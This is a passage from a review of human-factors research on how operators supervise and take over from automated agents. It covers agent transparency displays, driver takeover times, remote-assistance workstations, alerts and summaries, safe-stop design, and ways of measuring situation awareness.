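All three groups could answer the first four questions from their screens, and they averaged 78, 78 and 76 percent on them. A statistical test that combined the four answers found a difference between the groups (p = 0.014), but the follow-up comparisons found none. Because the averages were so close, any difference must be in which questions each group did well on.

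The groups differed greatly on the last two questions, but the status-only group had no zones on its map, so Boyce and colleagues thought the comparison unfair and left these questions out of the main analysis. The scores show that people can read a display and remember what was on it. An operator might need this form of local awareness, but participants in this study never had to use it.

Adding projections and uncertainty to the display had no measurable benefit. When asked which part of the display they had found useful, 12 of the 15 students in the third group named the current-status icon, and none named the projected status or the uncertainty. In the second group, 11 of 15 named the zones. The third group's display included everything the second group had, but the students apparently relied on its simplest part.

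The groups were so small that the study could easily have missed a moderate effect, and the researchers say it serves better as a pilot. It also could not test whether transparency helps people catch errors, because the students only watched and could not correct the robot or take control of it.

Later experiments with the same robot had conflicting results. Selkowitz and colleagues (2017) found that people understood the situation better and predicted what would happen more accurately when they could see hazards, constraints and uncertainty. Their eyes also rested longer on the display, which suggests that they were processing more. In another experiment, adding the factors behind the information on the robot's main display did not improve awareness.

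### A guide that is wrong one time in three

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments that come closer to the problem at Tempe, because the participants were busy and the agent made mistakes. Each experiment had three groups of 20 participants, recruited through a university.

Every participant supervised a convoy of three vehicles through three simulated missions of about half an hour each. Icons on a map marked possible dangers, such as fog or a roadside bomb. Text messages from a commander confirmed some of these dangers and reported that others had cleared. Six times per mission, an agent called RoboLeader suggested a detour, which the participant had to accept or reject. Two of the six suggestions were wrong, and participants who had kept up with the map and the messages had enough information to identify them. Meanwhile, participants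 had to look for threats in the vehicles' camera pictures and answer questions about the situation.

One group received only the suggestion. Another also received the reason for it, such as a possible bomb. The last group received the suggestion, the reason, and the age of the report behind the reason, such as one or six hours.

In the first experiment, the map showed dangers on the planned route only. In the second, it showed dangers on the detour as well, and RoboLeader's explanations were longer, listing each danger and how much weight it had. The averages work out as follows:

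| Experiment and display | Wrong suggestions accepted | Right suggestions rejected | Correct decisions out of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: suggestion only | 54% | 7% | 14.1 |
| First: with reason | 19% | 9% | 15.7 |
| First: with reason and age | 44% | 6% | 14.7 |
| Second: suggestion only | 17% | 31% | 13.2 |
| Second: with reasons | 15% | 32% | 13.3 |
| Second: with reasons and age | 25% | 26% | 13.4 |

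#### Why a short reason helped

In the first experiment, people who were given no reasons for the agent's suggestions accepted more than half of the wrong ones, and six of the 20 accepted every wrong one. Adding a reason cut wrong acceptances by about two thirds. It hardly increased rejections of right suggestions, so people had become better at telling good advice from bad rather than simply more suspicious of the agent.

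The reasons probably helped because participants could check them. If RoboLeader recommended a detour to avoid a bomb and the commander had just reported the road clear, the participant could see what the agent had got wrong. The message "Detour recommended" alone gave participants nothing to compare with the commander's report.

Also showing people the age of the report undid much of the benefit. They accepted more than twice as many wrong suggestions as those who saw the reason alone, a statistically significant difference. Wright and colleagues had included the age to make people think about the quality of the information, but concluded that it created ambiguity, which people resolved by deferring to the agent. A bomb reported four hours earlier might or might not still be there, and the display didn't help people decide.

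They also describe the problem as too much information, which is less convincing because the addition was a single number. The people who saw it did not rate their workload higher than the other groups did, and they felt less time pressure than those who saw only the reason.

#### Better awareness, worse decisions

The questions during the missions were mainly about the environment: what was near the convoy, what had influenced the participant's choice of route, and what threats lay ahead. They measured global awareness, and nothing tested how well participants understood RoboLeader.

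People who saw the reason and its age scored highest on noticing what was around the convoy, averaging 3.9 out of 18 points, but they also accepted many of the wrong suggestions. Those who saw only the reason scored lowest, averaging 0.1, and accepted the fewest wrong suggestions. The researchers suspect that people who saw the age were neglecting the route decisions, which gave them more time to look around. These people also tended to score highest on predicting threats, although the differences were weaker.

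The experimenters would have picked the wrong display if they had measured only global awareness or asked people which agent they trusted. The group that saw the reason alone made the best decisions but trusted the agent least. Trust was significantly higher in the group that also saw the reason's age.

#### When people could see both routes

In the second experiment, the differences between displays were too small to rule out chance. Wright and colleagues still thought the age of the information seemed to encourage complacency, but these results support that idea only weakly. Individual differences mattered more than in the first experiment. People with lower working memory capacity accepted more wrong suggestions, and people whose attitudes to automation suggested a tendency to complacency made worse decisions overall.

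When RoboLeader gave no reasons, people who could see both routes seem to have been more willing to overrule it than people in the other experiment, who could see only one, but no better at judging when to do so. They accepted only 17 percent of the wrong suggestions, compared with 54 percent. But they also rejected 31 percent of the right suggestions, compared with 7 percent, and made no more correct decisions. The comparison therefore doesn't show that people who know enough about the environment can do without the agent's reasons.

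The simple map with a short reason produced the most correct decisions of the six combinations. The long explanations in the second experiment were not as successful. Because both the map and the explanations changed, the comparison does not show which one caused the difference.

Neither experiment tested a takeover. The simulation paused while participants decided, RoboLeader always announced that a decision was due, and nobody had to drive the convoy manually.

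### When people have to step in

The studies of supervision provide better evidence about stepping in. *Human Performance Benefits of the Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2021) reports three experiments in which licensed operators ran a simulated nuclear plant. Van de Merwe and colleagues summarise the experiments in their review.

In the first two experiments, the more transparent displays showed the activity of the automatic devices beside the equipment they controlled. Operators could also open more detailed displays, and they received spoken information about what the automation was doing. With this help they responded faster to faults, detected more deviations in the plant and completed more of their goals. They also found the work less complex.

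Operators' self-rated awareness did not improve in the first experiment, where the messages covered only which equipment had failed, but it did in the second, where they also covered why. This fits the convoy result, in which a brief reason helped more than a notification alone. Operators in the first experiment still handled faults better, so a designer who relied on their ratings would have missed the display's benefit.

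In the third experiment, one agent started up the whole plant from cold. Operators monitored it and had to intervene if it was interrupted. Two extra displays made the agent more transparent by showing which part of the sequence it was carrying out, what it had done so far, any alerts, and the actions still to come. Yet operators with these displays knew no more about the state of the plant than operators without them, and they detected fewer deviations and did less checking. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that people struggled to monitor the agent and the plant at the same time, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant.

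Two drone studies, from 2014 and 2015, had better results. Participants supervised several drones, steered them manually to avoid hazards, and marked items of interest on the ground. In the more transparent version, a drone showed changes to its flight path or described its limits in ordinary language. For example, it could display a request for the operator to control its altitude and speed while it continued to follow its path. With this version, participants' awareness improved and their workload fell. Some evidence also suggested that they began evasive manoeuvres sooner.

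A message like this leaves the operator little to work out, because it states which part of the job is now hers and which part the drone can still do. The cold-start displays contained far more information about the agent, but the operator had to find the part that required her to act.

Guznov and colleagues (2020) tested a much weaker message with a small robot that people had to put back on course whenever it left its track. One version of the robot's messages said that it saw an obstacle on the left and would turn right. The other added that this was to avoid a collision. The longer messages raised workload and did not affect awareness or performance. Most people would guess why a robot turns away from an obstacle, so the experiment is better evidence against stating the obvious than against explaining what an agent expects to happen.

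### Does transparency keep operators in the loop?

The main experiments tested quite different things:

| Experiment | Awareness measured | What went wrong | Effect of more transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues | None | Some proposals were wrong | People caught more of the errors |
| Boyce and colleagues | Mostly local | Nothing that people could correct | No clear effect |
| Wright and colleagues, first | Global | A third of suggestions were wrong | A reason helped; adding its age did harm |
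| Wright and colleagues, second | Global | A third of suggestions were wrong | No clear effect |
| Skraaning and Jamieson, first two | Operators' own ratings | Faults in the plant | Faster responses, more deviations detected |
| Skraaning and Jamieson, third | Global | Faults and interruptions during start-up | Fewer deviations detected |

Several laboratories, using different tasks, have found that transparency can help people judge a suggestion when asked to. There is also reasonable evidence that it helps trained operators handle faults when the information appears beside the equipment it concerns.

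Little evidence supports the stronger claim that transparency keeps an operator ready to take over from an agent that suddenly fails. With no prompt that a decision is due, the operator has to notice that something is wrong, work out what the agent has stopped doing, and do it herself. The nuclear cold start is the experiment in the table closest to this situation, and it is the one in which the extra displays did harm.

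Most of the agents in these experiments were also too unreliable to test the claim. RoboLeader gave bad advice twice in every half-hour mission, so people had good reason to read its explanations. The automation conundrum is about agents that hardly ever fail, and a few hours with an unreliable one cannot show whether people would notice a bad reason after a thousand good ones.

Local awareness still matters for a takeover, but a test that measures nothing else will overstate how ready the operator is.

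### How transparency goes wrong

When a transparent display fails to help, the remedy depends on the reason. Deleting text may relieve an overloaded operator, but it won't help one who has misunderstood a number. The different failures leave different traces in the results:

| Problem | What to look for | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Overload | Workload rises and decisions become slower or worse | Rare in these experiments |
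| Ambiguity | Decisions get worse although workload does not rise | The age of reports in the first convoy experiment |
| Distraction from the environment | People follow the agent but miss events around it | The separate displays in the nuclear cold start |
| Persuasion | People accept more suggestions, both right and wrong | Suggestive, but not tested directly |
| Neglect | People ignore the added information and results stay the same | Projections in the squad robot study |

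The objection most people think of first, that transparency causes **overload**, has little support. Only two of the 17 studies in the review found that workload rose. The study with the robot on a track attributed the rise to the extra reading. In the other, which used a squad robot, people's eyes rested longer on the display, and that may have been a sign of interest. In several studies workload fell, presumably because people no longer had to guess what the agent was doing. However, most of the tasks were fairly undemanding, so the results provide little evidence about operators who have to read an explanation during an emergency.

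Ambiguity is harder to detect, because the people affected may not feel that anything is wrong. Participants who saw the age of RoboLeader's information rated the agent as easy to use. An experimenter has to compare decisions made with and without the ambiguous item to find the problem. Before building anything, a designer can also ask what the operator should do differently if the number is six instead of one. If nobody on the design team can answer, operators probably can't either.

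**Distraction** did not appear in every experiment that tested for it. In the first convoy experiment, people who were given reasons spotted as many threats in the camera pictures as people who were not, and those given only the reason raised fewer false alarms. In a study of the squad robot, more information about the robot made little difference to how accurately people found targets around it. The cold-start result may therefore depend on where the information was, because operators had to look at separate displays, while a convoy participant could read a short message at a glance. It may also depend on how much there was to follow, since a nuclear plant changes in more ways than a map with a few icons.

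Persuasion is the most dangerous possibility, because it looks like success on most measures. People agree with the agent more often, decide faster, check less and say they trust it. If the agent is usually right, they also make more correct decisions. The harm appears only when the experimenter looks separately at the cases where the agent's suggestion was wrong.

The first convoy experiment gives weak evidence for this. When the age of a report was added to its reason, people accepted more of the wrong suggestions and slightly more of the right ones, though the second increase could be due to chance. Their trust also rose. But the added information didn't make the message more eloquent, so a tendency to defer when faced with ambiguity explains the result at least as well.

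A reason on its own had the opposite effect when participants could check it against the commander's messages. Without those messages, "possible bomb ahead" would have been a convincing reason for every detour, including the pointless ones. Many operators have no such check, because the agent's sensors are their only source of information about the place where it is working. An experiment on persuasion should therefore compare people who can check the agent's reasons with people who can't, and include some reasons that are plausible but false.

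**Neglect** does the least harm, but it wastes effort and can mislead the designer. Projections made no difference in the squad robot study, probably because the students never used them. The students had no decision to make, and the icons for the robot's projected and current status looked much alike. Boyce and colleagues recommended making the icons less similar. A designer who read only the result might conclude that operators do not benefit from projections.

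### Is the idea at fault, or the displays?

Supporters of transparency can fairly reply that many of these experiments tested poor displays, and the three nuclear experiments seem to support this. The same researchers got good results when information about the automation appeared beside the equipment and bad results when it appeared on separate screens. The third experiment also used a different kind of automation and gave operators a different job, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of placement. Still, placement probably explains part of the difference, and designers can change it.

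Another defence is that researchers mean different things by the same level of transparency. Rajabiyazdi and Jamieson made this complaint in a 2020 review of transparency models and concluded that attempts to validate the models were mostly incomplete or inconclusive. Experimenters who used the SAT model had disagreed about what information belonged to each level, and studies of similar tasks had produced inconsistent results.

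The army experiments illustrate the difficulty. The squad robot display showed the agent's reasoning as coloured zones on a map, while the convoy display gave a written reason for a particular suggestion. The third and most transparent squad display added projections and uncertainty. The third convoy display added the age of a report, which is neither a projection nor an estimate of uncertainty. Wright and colleagues did not claim that this display was SAT level 3, but a reader who sees "level 3" in both papers could easily count them as two failures of the same idea.

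If supporters count every good result as evidence for transparency and blame every bad one on the display, no experiment can count against transparency. They need to say beforehand which piece of information should improve which decision, and then find out whether people used it.

The usual experimental design makes it hard to separate the effect of the kind of information from the effect of the amount. All 17 studies in the review compared less information with more, so a display that added a new kind of information also showed more information overall. If people did better, they may have needed the added item, but if they did worse, either the item or the amount could be the cause. Van de Merwe and colleagues therefore call for research into which kinds of information are worth showing.

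A more useful experiment would vary the content of the message while keeping its length constant. In the drone search, half the operators could see a warning that sending drone 1 to the quarry would leave the upper ridge unsearched, and the other half could see an equally long note about how the planner had calculated the route. Leaving the ridge would be a mistake in only some of the trials. If the warning is useful, the operators who see it should stop the drone more often than the other operators in those trials, but not in the rest.

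## Bringing the operator back: alerts, takeovers and practice

A display helps only if the operator is looking at it. The operator may be reading, talking on the phone or working with another agent when an agent suddenly needs them. Researchers use the term "takeover" for when control passes from the agent to the operator. Some takeovers are planned, such as when a self-driving car nears the end of the motorway, and others follow an unexpected fault.

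### From the alert to the first useful action

Imagine a driver who is reading while her car drives itself along a motorway at 120 km/h. Another car has crashed in her lane, and the software can't deal with it. She has to go through six steps:

1. **Notice the request.** She hears a chime.
2. **Look.** She raises her eyes to the road, then checks the mirrors.
3. **Rebuild awareness of the environment.** A wreck blocks her lane, and a lorry is coming up in the next one.
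4. **Learn what the agent was doing and why it stopped.** The car was holding its lane and speed, and it will not steer round the wreck.
5. **Decide.** The lorry leaves no room to change lanes, so she has to brake.
6. **Act.** She presses the pedal hard enough to stop in time.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) divides a takeover in much the same way but has no separate step for learning about the agent. That step matters because a driver who thinks the car is still braking may brake too gently.

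The steps overlap, and her hands will probably reach the wheel before she understands what is happening. She can reach for it as soon as she hears the chime, because the movement is the same whatever is on the road. To choose between braking and changing lanes, she first has to look at the traffic. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) cites two studies in which the time drivers took to get physically ready hardly changed from one situation to another, possibly because the movement is largely a reflex.

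For this reason, their review measures takeover time up to the driver's first conscious input. Researchers usually count an input as conscious once the wheel has turned more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal has moved more than 10 percent. Even this may be too early, since a startled driver can stamp on the brake without knowing what is ahead. Liang and colleagues use the term "rush control" for the response of a driver who has had too little time to understand the situation. A car that gives up control as soon as it senses hands on the wheel makes this response more likely.

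### How long drivers take

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 experiments with 4,556 participants, nearly all in driving simulators. They measured the time from the takeover request, or from the critical event if there was no request, until the driver intervened. The average was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for particular conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Where an experiment had compared two conditions directly, they calculated the difference:

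| Comparison | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long warning time rather than short | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand rather than alert | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic rather than none | +0.49 s |
| Reading or watching something hands-free, rather than no other task | +0.29 s |
| Being able to anticipate the request | −0.54 s |
| A request rather than none | −0.58 s |
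| Second takeover rather than first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration rather than a visual signal alone | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation, and sound or vibration each come from five or fewer studies.

Drivers with more warning took longer to take over, presumably because they had more time. They averaged 2.25 seconds in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in the least urgent ones. The longest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Takeover time therefore depends partly on how fast people can take over and partly on how much they hurry, and Zhang and colleagues call for research that separates the two.

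Participants responded a second faster once they had experienced a takeover, which is a reason for caution about all these numbers. After one takeover in a simulator, they probably expected another. A car owner who has gone six months without a request does not expect one, and may respond more slowly than even the first-time participants.

Average response times also don't show how slow the slowest drivers are. Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in their slides on the meta-analysis, *Transition from automated to manual driving*, that collisions come from the outliers. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues include, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average to respond, with a standard deviation of 1.84. If their times followed a log-normal curve, as response times often do, about one driver in twelve needed more than 7 seconds and about one in a hundred needed more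 than 10. The situation was not urgent, so some of them might have been able to respond faster. But the experiment measured only the time to the first input, and a driver needs more time after that to complete the manoeuvre.

Takeovers on real roads were faster, with Liang and colleagues calculating an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. The people in those cars were probably test drivers whose job was to watch the road, so we can infer little from this average about how quickly someone who has been reading would take over.

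None of these studies can show how much warning is enough, because they measured how soon drivers intervened and not whether they did the right thing, and a driver can take over quickly and still crash.

### Early warning or late alarm

The time budget is the time between the request and the moment the automation reaches its limit. Seven seconds is a common choice in experiments, but the study that made it popular found that drivers still had low situation awareness with that much warning. Drivers in that study acted after 2.1 seconds on average with a 5-second budget, and after 2.9 seconds with a 7-second budget. Liang and colleagues report that drivers tend to respond quickly but poorly when the budget is tight, and that they drive more steadily and have fewer accidents when it is longer.

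Recommended time budgets range from 5 to 15 seconds, partly because researchers have used different criteria. One team tested warnings from 3 to 60 seconds and considered 10 seconds acceptable for a safe and efficient takeover. In another study, elderly drivers preferred 45 seconds over 15.

If a request comes very early, the driver may look up, see an empty road, take the request for a false alarm and go back to her book. Extra time also adds little safety beyond a certain point.

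A designer can avoid much of this by separating the early warning from the alarm. The early warning can tell the driver what is coming and when, for example "Roadworks in 40 seconds. Get ready to drive", so an empty road doesn't contradict it. The alarm follows when the driver has to act, and should include a sound or vibration because she may not be looking at the screen. Early warnings work only for problems the agent can foresee, and drivers will start to ignore them if most come to nothing.

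The agent can also gain time by slowing down. A car that detects a wreck 233 metres ahead is 7 seconds away from it at 120 km/h, but 14 seconds away at 60 km/h. Braking uses up some of the extra time, and slowing sharply on a motorway endangers the cars behind. Designers should therefore have the car start slowing as soon as it becomes uncertain, rather than when it hands over control.

Liang and colleagues favour budgets that adapt to the driver and the situation. They define a "takeover buffer" as the time budget minus the takeover time, and suggest keeping it small but positive. With a budget of 10 seconds, a driver who needs 4 has a buffer of 6, and one who needs 11 has a buffer of −1. A car that detects its driver looking at a phone could request a takeover sooner. The idea is sensible, but Liang and colleagues describe their account of how time budget, takeover time and performance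 are related as a hypothesis that still needs testing. A car also cannot lengthen the budget when it detects the problem late.

### What the alert should explain

A chime gets the driver's attention, but she still has to work out what is happening and what to do. Adding an explanation might help her do that faster, or it might give her something to read when she should be looking at the road.

Avetisyan, Ayoub and Zhou (2022), in *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving*, compared explanations aimed at Endsley's three levels of awareness. They recruited 340 US drivers online and showed them six short videos of a self-driving car doing something puzzling, such as stopping for no visible reason before a pedestrian stepped out from behind a bus. One group got no explanation. The others got one of three versions, either as text or as text with a voice. In the pedestrian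 video the versions built up like this:

| Aimed at | Text added |
|---|---|
| Perceiving | "Running pedestrian detected" |
| Understanding | "Pedestrian has an intention to cross the street" |
| Projecting | "90% risk of hitting a pedestrian" |

Each video paused partway through for three questions, one for each level of awareness. People who got any explanation answered more questions correctly than people who got none. Scores did not differ significantly between the three versions of the explanation, so people told only what the car had detected did about as well as people given the full set of messages. Adding a voice helped slightly.

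Trust was significantly higher with the version that stopped at understanding than with the shorter explanation, the longer one, or none. But this version also led to a higher workload than the shorter explanation or none. Avetisyan and colleagues suggest that people were working to interpret what they saw, and that they could guess the risk without reading the third line.

This study is weak evidence about takeovers, although its results are useful for choosing what to test next. Participants watched videos of 30 to 45 seconds, had no other task and never had to drive. They could almost answer some of the questions by repeating the explanation they had just received. Picking "pedestrian" from a list also does not show that a person knows whether to brake.

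The same paper describes an earlier experiment by Koo and colleagues that did involve driving, in which a car braked by itself to avoid an obstacle. Drivers who heard only what the car was doing performed worse, because they tried to take back control without understanding its behavior. Drivers who heard both the action and the reason were the safest but had the highest workload.

The alert should therefore contain only the fact that would change the driver's response. "Brake: lane blocked" is better than "Take over", as long as the car is right about the lane. She can learn afterwards why the car could not handle the wreck. In a study by Körber and colleagues, explanations given after the takeover improved people's understanding of the system without reducing their trust.

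### When the operator was never there

A driver who looks up can see the road, feel the car's speed and hear the traffic, but a remote operator has only what the cameras and sensors send, often with a delay. She may also be joining the situation for the first time, with no earlier picture of it to update.

Researchers at the German Aerospace Center built a workplace for operators who help automated shuttle buses that get stuck. Its seven screens show camera images, the vehicle's technical state, a map and a list of requests. The operator approves a manoeuvre, marks a path round an obstacle or selects a new route, and the vehicle carries it out, steering itself.

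In *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance*, Schrank, Walocha and colleagues (2023) tested a workplace for remote vehicle assistance with 34 engineers aged 23 to 31. In one scenario, a vehicle had stopped at a puddle because reflections interfered with its sensors. In another, a parked car blocked the lane, and in the third, the road was closed. Participants solved each problem both on its own and while doing a memory task, in which they compared each number they heard with the previous one or the one before that.

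The operators accepted requests after about 6 to 8 seconds on average, then took another 29 to 54 seconds to solve the problem. Even the puddle took about half a minute, although they only had to look at it and give clearance. At 50 km/h, a vehicle that kept moving for the 36 to 60 seconds between request and solution would cover 500 to 840 metres.

People did not accept requests more slowly with the harder memory task. They did take longer to solve the problems than with the easier one, though not significantly longer than with no memory task, and they rated their own awareness lower. Clicking "Accept" takes little thought, so a control centre that measures only how fast its staff accept requests would miss the effect of overload.

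Schrank and colleagues conclude that participants had sufficient awareness, but they base this on ratings and did not compare the workplace with another. The experimenter had already walked every participant through the same three scenarios, and the system suggested what to do. The obstacle in the clearance scenario was always a puddle, so an operator who had stopped looking carefully would have done just as well in the experiment, but could later mistake a hole for a puddle.

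#### Indicators of what a scene means

A raw camera picture can take a long time to interpret. In *A Framework for Semantics-based Situational Awareness during Mobile Robot Deployments*, Ruan, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) tried to shorten this work by having a search robot give scores from 0 to 1 for signs of human activity, danger to the robot, radiation, and noise in its laser sensor.

The robot's software scores human activity by looking for belongings. Keys, glasses or a phone count for more than a backpack because people usually carry them on their bodies. Objects lying close together also count for more than scattered ones. The software scores danger by recognising hazard signs, and gives more weight to severe and nearby hazards.

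The software can also merge the scores into one signal that a scene needs the operator's attention. Before rescaling, the formula is

R = Σ Sᵢ × e^(Sᵢ / 0.99)

where each Sᵢ is one of the scores. The exponential makes high scores count extra. A single score of 0.9 gives R = 2.23, while three scores of 0.3 give only 1.22, although both add up to 0.9. One strong sign of a victim is thus harder to bury under several weak signals. The weights are the designers' judgement, however, and the combined number does not reveal whether the robot has found a set of keys or a radiation source. An operator should see the separate scores next to it.

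A second paper, *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness* (Ruan, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025), tested three of the separate scores. People searched a mock disaster site with a robot for five minutes at a time, once with the indicators and once without. The robot followed a planned route unless they switched to driving it by hand. While searching, they also had to judge whether pairs of three-dimensional shapes were identical or mirror images, so their attention was often off the robot.

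With the indicators, the 14 people in the analysis switched control mode sooner when the situation changed, reported less workload and trusted their awareness more. They did not find significantly more victims or complete the route significantly more often. The paper compared 12 measures without correcting for the number of tests. With the usual strict correction, none of the differences would be significant.

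A rising score also set off a warning sound, which the other condition lacked. Participants may therefore have switched faster only because they were responding to a sound, as people do in cars. Some waited for the three-second sound to end before they switched. A fair test would use the same sound in both conditions and show the meaning of the scene in only one.

#### An assistant that tracks mission risk

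A NASA wildfire simulation shows how much a supervisor can miss without an alert. Ten certified drone pilots each supervised four drones mapping a fire, in trials of about 15 minutes. In one type of trial, a drone's battery started to drain unusually fast. In the other, worsening weather reduced visibility for all four drones.

In *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Wildland Firefighting*, Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues compared a basic control station with one that had an automated assistant. The assistant showed mission risk as a number from 0 to 100, with a small graph of the past four minutes. It sent a chat message whenever the risk changed and recommended an action when the number reached 50. Pilots could type "why" to get the reason.

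| Event | Pilots who acted without the assistant | Pilots who acted with it |
|---|---|---|
| Failing battery | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Worsening weather | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

In the weather trials, pilots with the assistant acted after 34 seconds on average. Of the pilots without it, five acted after 67 seconds on average and five never acted.

The pilots' ratings of their own awareness after each trial barely differed, averaging 27.25 with the assistant and 27.40 without it, out of a possible 46. Eight pilots had failed to act on a dying battery, but the average rating did not reflect this. People who don't know they have missed something have no reason to rate themselves lower.

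The result is strong evidence that alerts help, but only weak evidence that the pilots understood the situation. The experimenters had scripted the assistant's messages, and its recommendations suited the events. Nine of the ten pilots followed the recommendations in both trials, and only half opened a preview before acting. Those nine might have followed a bad recommendation just as readily.

### A summary of what changed

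Operators who have been away need to update what they know. A summary should help them do this faster than a complete log, in which most entries are unimportant or already out of date. The case for catch-up summaries rests mostly on this kind of reasoning rather than experiments. NASA's four-minute graph is a simple summary, but pilots in the simulation saw it together with alerts and recommendations, so the results can't show how much the graph itself contributed.

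Return to the search for the missing walker. Drone 1 is at the quarry, and the operator has been on the phone to the police since 16:13. At 16:21 the planner crashes. Her screen could show this:

"Planner failed 16:21. You now control all drones. Turn drone 2 back by 16:23. Drone 1 by 16:27."

It takes about five seconds to read. It covers who is in charge and which deadlines she now has to meet, and it omits the history. Once she has turned drone 2 round, a second message can correct what she still believes from before the call:

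"Since 16:13: Drone 3 landed, low battery. Quarry half searched, nothing found. Fog now due on ridge at 16:30, not 16:40."

The order matters more than the wording. If the fog were mentioned first, she might spend her two minutes on the ridge and lose drone 2.

Designers can easily overlook two things that such a summary needs. The first is a separate program that keeps its own record of every drone's position, battery and controller, because the planner has crashed and can't write the message. The second is an estimate of when the operator was last paying attention. If the program uses her last mouse click, it may leave out events that happened while she was staring at the screen but thinking about the phone call. She should be able to change the summary's starting time.

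A summary also directs the operator's attention to what its designer thought important, and away from everything else. It suits an operator with a minute or two to spare, but not a driver with only seven seconds, who has to spend them looking at the road.

### Scheduled manual practice

A message cannot restore a skill that the operator has lost. Regular manual work seems likely to help, but Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested only whether it improves monitoring, not whether it maintains skill.

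What operators practise may matter as much as how often they practise. A driver who steers by hand for twenty minutes on a clear road practises only the last step of a takeover, because she is already fully aware of the situation, knows she is in charge and has nothing to diagnose. To practise the whole takeover, she has to start out of the loop and respond to an unexpected alarm with a different cause from last time. That is too dangerous on a real road, so it should be done in a simulator. Ordinary manual driving in calm conditions is still needed to keep up her handling skills.

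Stensrud, Simonsen and colleagues (2024), in *Situation Awareness Training as a Prerequisite for Handling Complexity in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, propose a programme of this kind for people who supervise military drones, though it has no results yet. Trainees first learn what the drones can do in simple and complex surroundings, then see how the drones' need for help changes with conditions. Finally, they plan and carry out simulated missions, deciding when to step in and when to step back, and get feedback on each choice. The proposal emphasises planning for contingencies, since an operator who has already considered what to do if the planner fails has less to work out when it does.

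Practice is realistic only where someone can require it. A drone operator's employer can schedule an hour in the simulator, but a carmaker can't do that with its customers. It should therefore assume that drivers' skills will fade.

### When to plan a safe stop instead

An agent can't warn of a problem before detecting it. The designer should compare the time from detection to harm with the time a slow operator needs to complete all six steps, plus the time the machine needs to respond. If the time to harm is shorter, no alert can come early enough for that operator.

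| Trouble | Earliest warning | Who should deal with it |
|---|---|---|
| The car nears the end of the area it can drive in | Minutes | The operator, with a safe stop if she does not respond |
| A battery drains or fog thickens | Often minutes, if something tracks the trend | The operator, with an automatic return or landing as a backup |
| A person steps into the road | A few seconds or less | The agent |
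| The agent misreads the scene without noticing | None from the agent | A separate safety system |

At Tempe, the software registered the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, less than half the average takeover time in the meta-analysis. Even an alert at the first radar contact would have given the driver only 5.6 seconds, and drivers still had low awareness after seven. Drivers would also soon learn to ignore alarms that sounded for every object the car had not yet classified.

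According to Schrank and colleagues, German law requires that a remotely assisted vehicle on public roads be able to bring itself into a state of minimal risk, and its safety may not depend on a quick response from the remote operator. An operator who spends a minute assessing a puddle therefore delays the passengers but doesn't endanger them. She also has a still scene to study, which is easier than catching up with a moving one.

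Stopping is not safe everywhere. A bus that halts on a level crossing or in a motorway lane creates a new hazard, and a hovering drone keeps using its battery. The designer has to specify a safe state for each place and each fault, and the agent may have to leave a dangerous spot before it stops. A snowstorm could still stop twenty vehicles at once, but none would keep driving toward an obstacle while waiting for the operator.

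The stop must also work after the failure that made it necessary. If the main computer has crashed or the front camera has failed, the vehicle needs brakes and sensors that don't depend on them. Volvo's emergency braking could have served as this backup at Tempe if Uber had not disabled it.

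## Testing whether operators are aware of both the environment and the agent

A designer who relies on an operator to step in has to find out whether she knows enough to do it. Awareness can't be observed directly, so testers ask the operator questions or infer what she knows from her eyes, body or actions. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, counted 38 tools for measuring awareness, most of which are variations on a few methods.

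### What each method measures and misses

#### Freezing the task

SAGAT, which Endsley introduced in 1988, normally needs a simulator. The tester freezes the simulation at a moment the operator cannot predict and blanks the screens. The operator then answers questions about the situation as it was just before the freeze, such as which drone had the least battery. The tester checks the answers against the simulator's records, and the task resumes.

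The operator cannot look anything up while the screens are blank, so SAGAT measures what she had in mind when they went blank, not whether she knew where to find the rest. It covers only the moments the tester chose and the questions the tester thought of.

A tester also cannot freeze a real drone in the air. Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023), in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, advise military testers to add a short simulator session or a tightly controlled exercise to the main trial and ask the questions there.

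#### Asking while the task runs

In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), which Durso and colleagues published in 1995, the task keeps running and the screens stay on during questioning. The operator gets a signal that a question is waiting and accepts it when she has time. The tester then measures how long she takes to answer correctly. She replies at once if she knows the answer, needs a little longer if she only knows where to find it, and has to search if she has lost track.

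SPAM lets the operator postpone a question, so it tends to test her in quiet moments, when she is most likely to know what is going on. A question about drone 3 may also prompt her to check drone 3, which improves the awareness the tester is trying to measure.

Other real-time probes don't signal that a question is waiting. For example, a colleague might radio the operator during the exercise to ask which drone is nearest the quarry. This is more natural, but the question can still direct her attention.

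#### Self-ratings

In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), the operator rates three things after the task: how well she understood the situation, how much attention it demanded, and how much attention she had to give. The score is

SART = understanding − (demand − supply)

Suppose an operator rates her understanding at 5 out of 7, the demand on her attention at 4 and her supply of attention at 6. Her SART score is 5 − (4 − 6) = 7. In a second mission the radio is busier, so she rates the demand at 7. Her score falls to 4, although she understood the situation just as well. This is why critics say that SART largely measures workload.

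When operators rate their own awareness, they also cannot account for what they failed to notice, as with the NASA pilots who missed a failing battery. People who have just succeeded tend to rate their awareness higher, regardless of what they knew at the time. In most of the experiments Endsley compared in 2020, SART scores did not correlate significantly with answers to probes.

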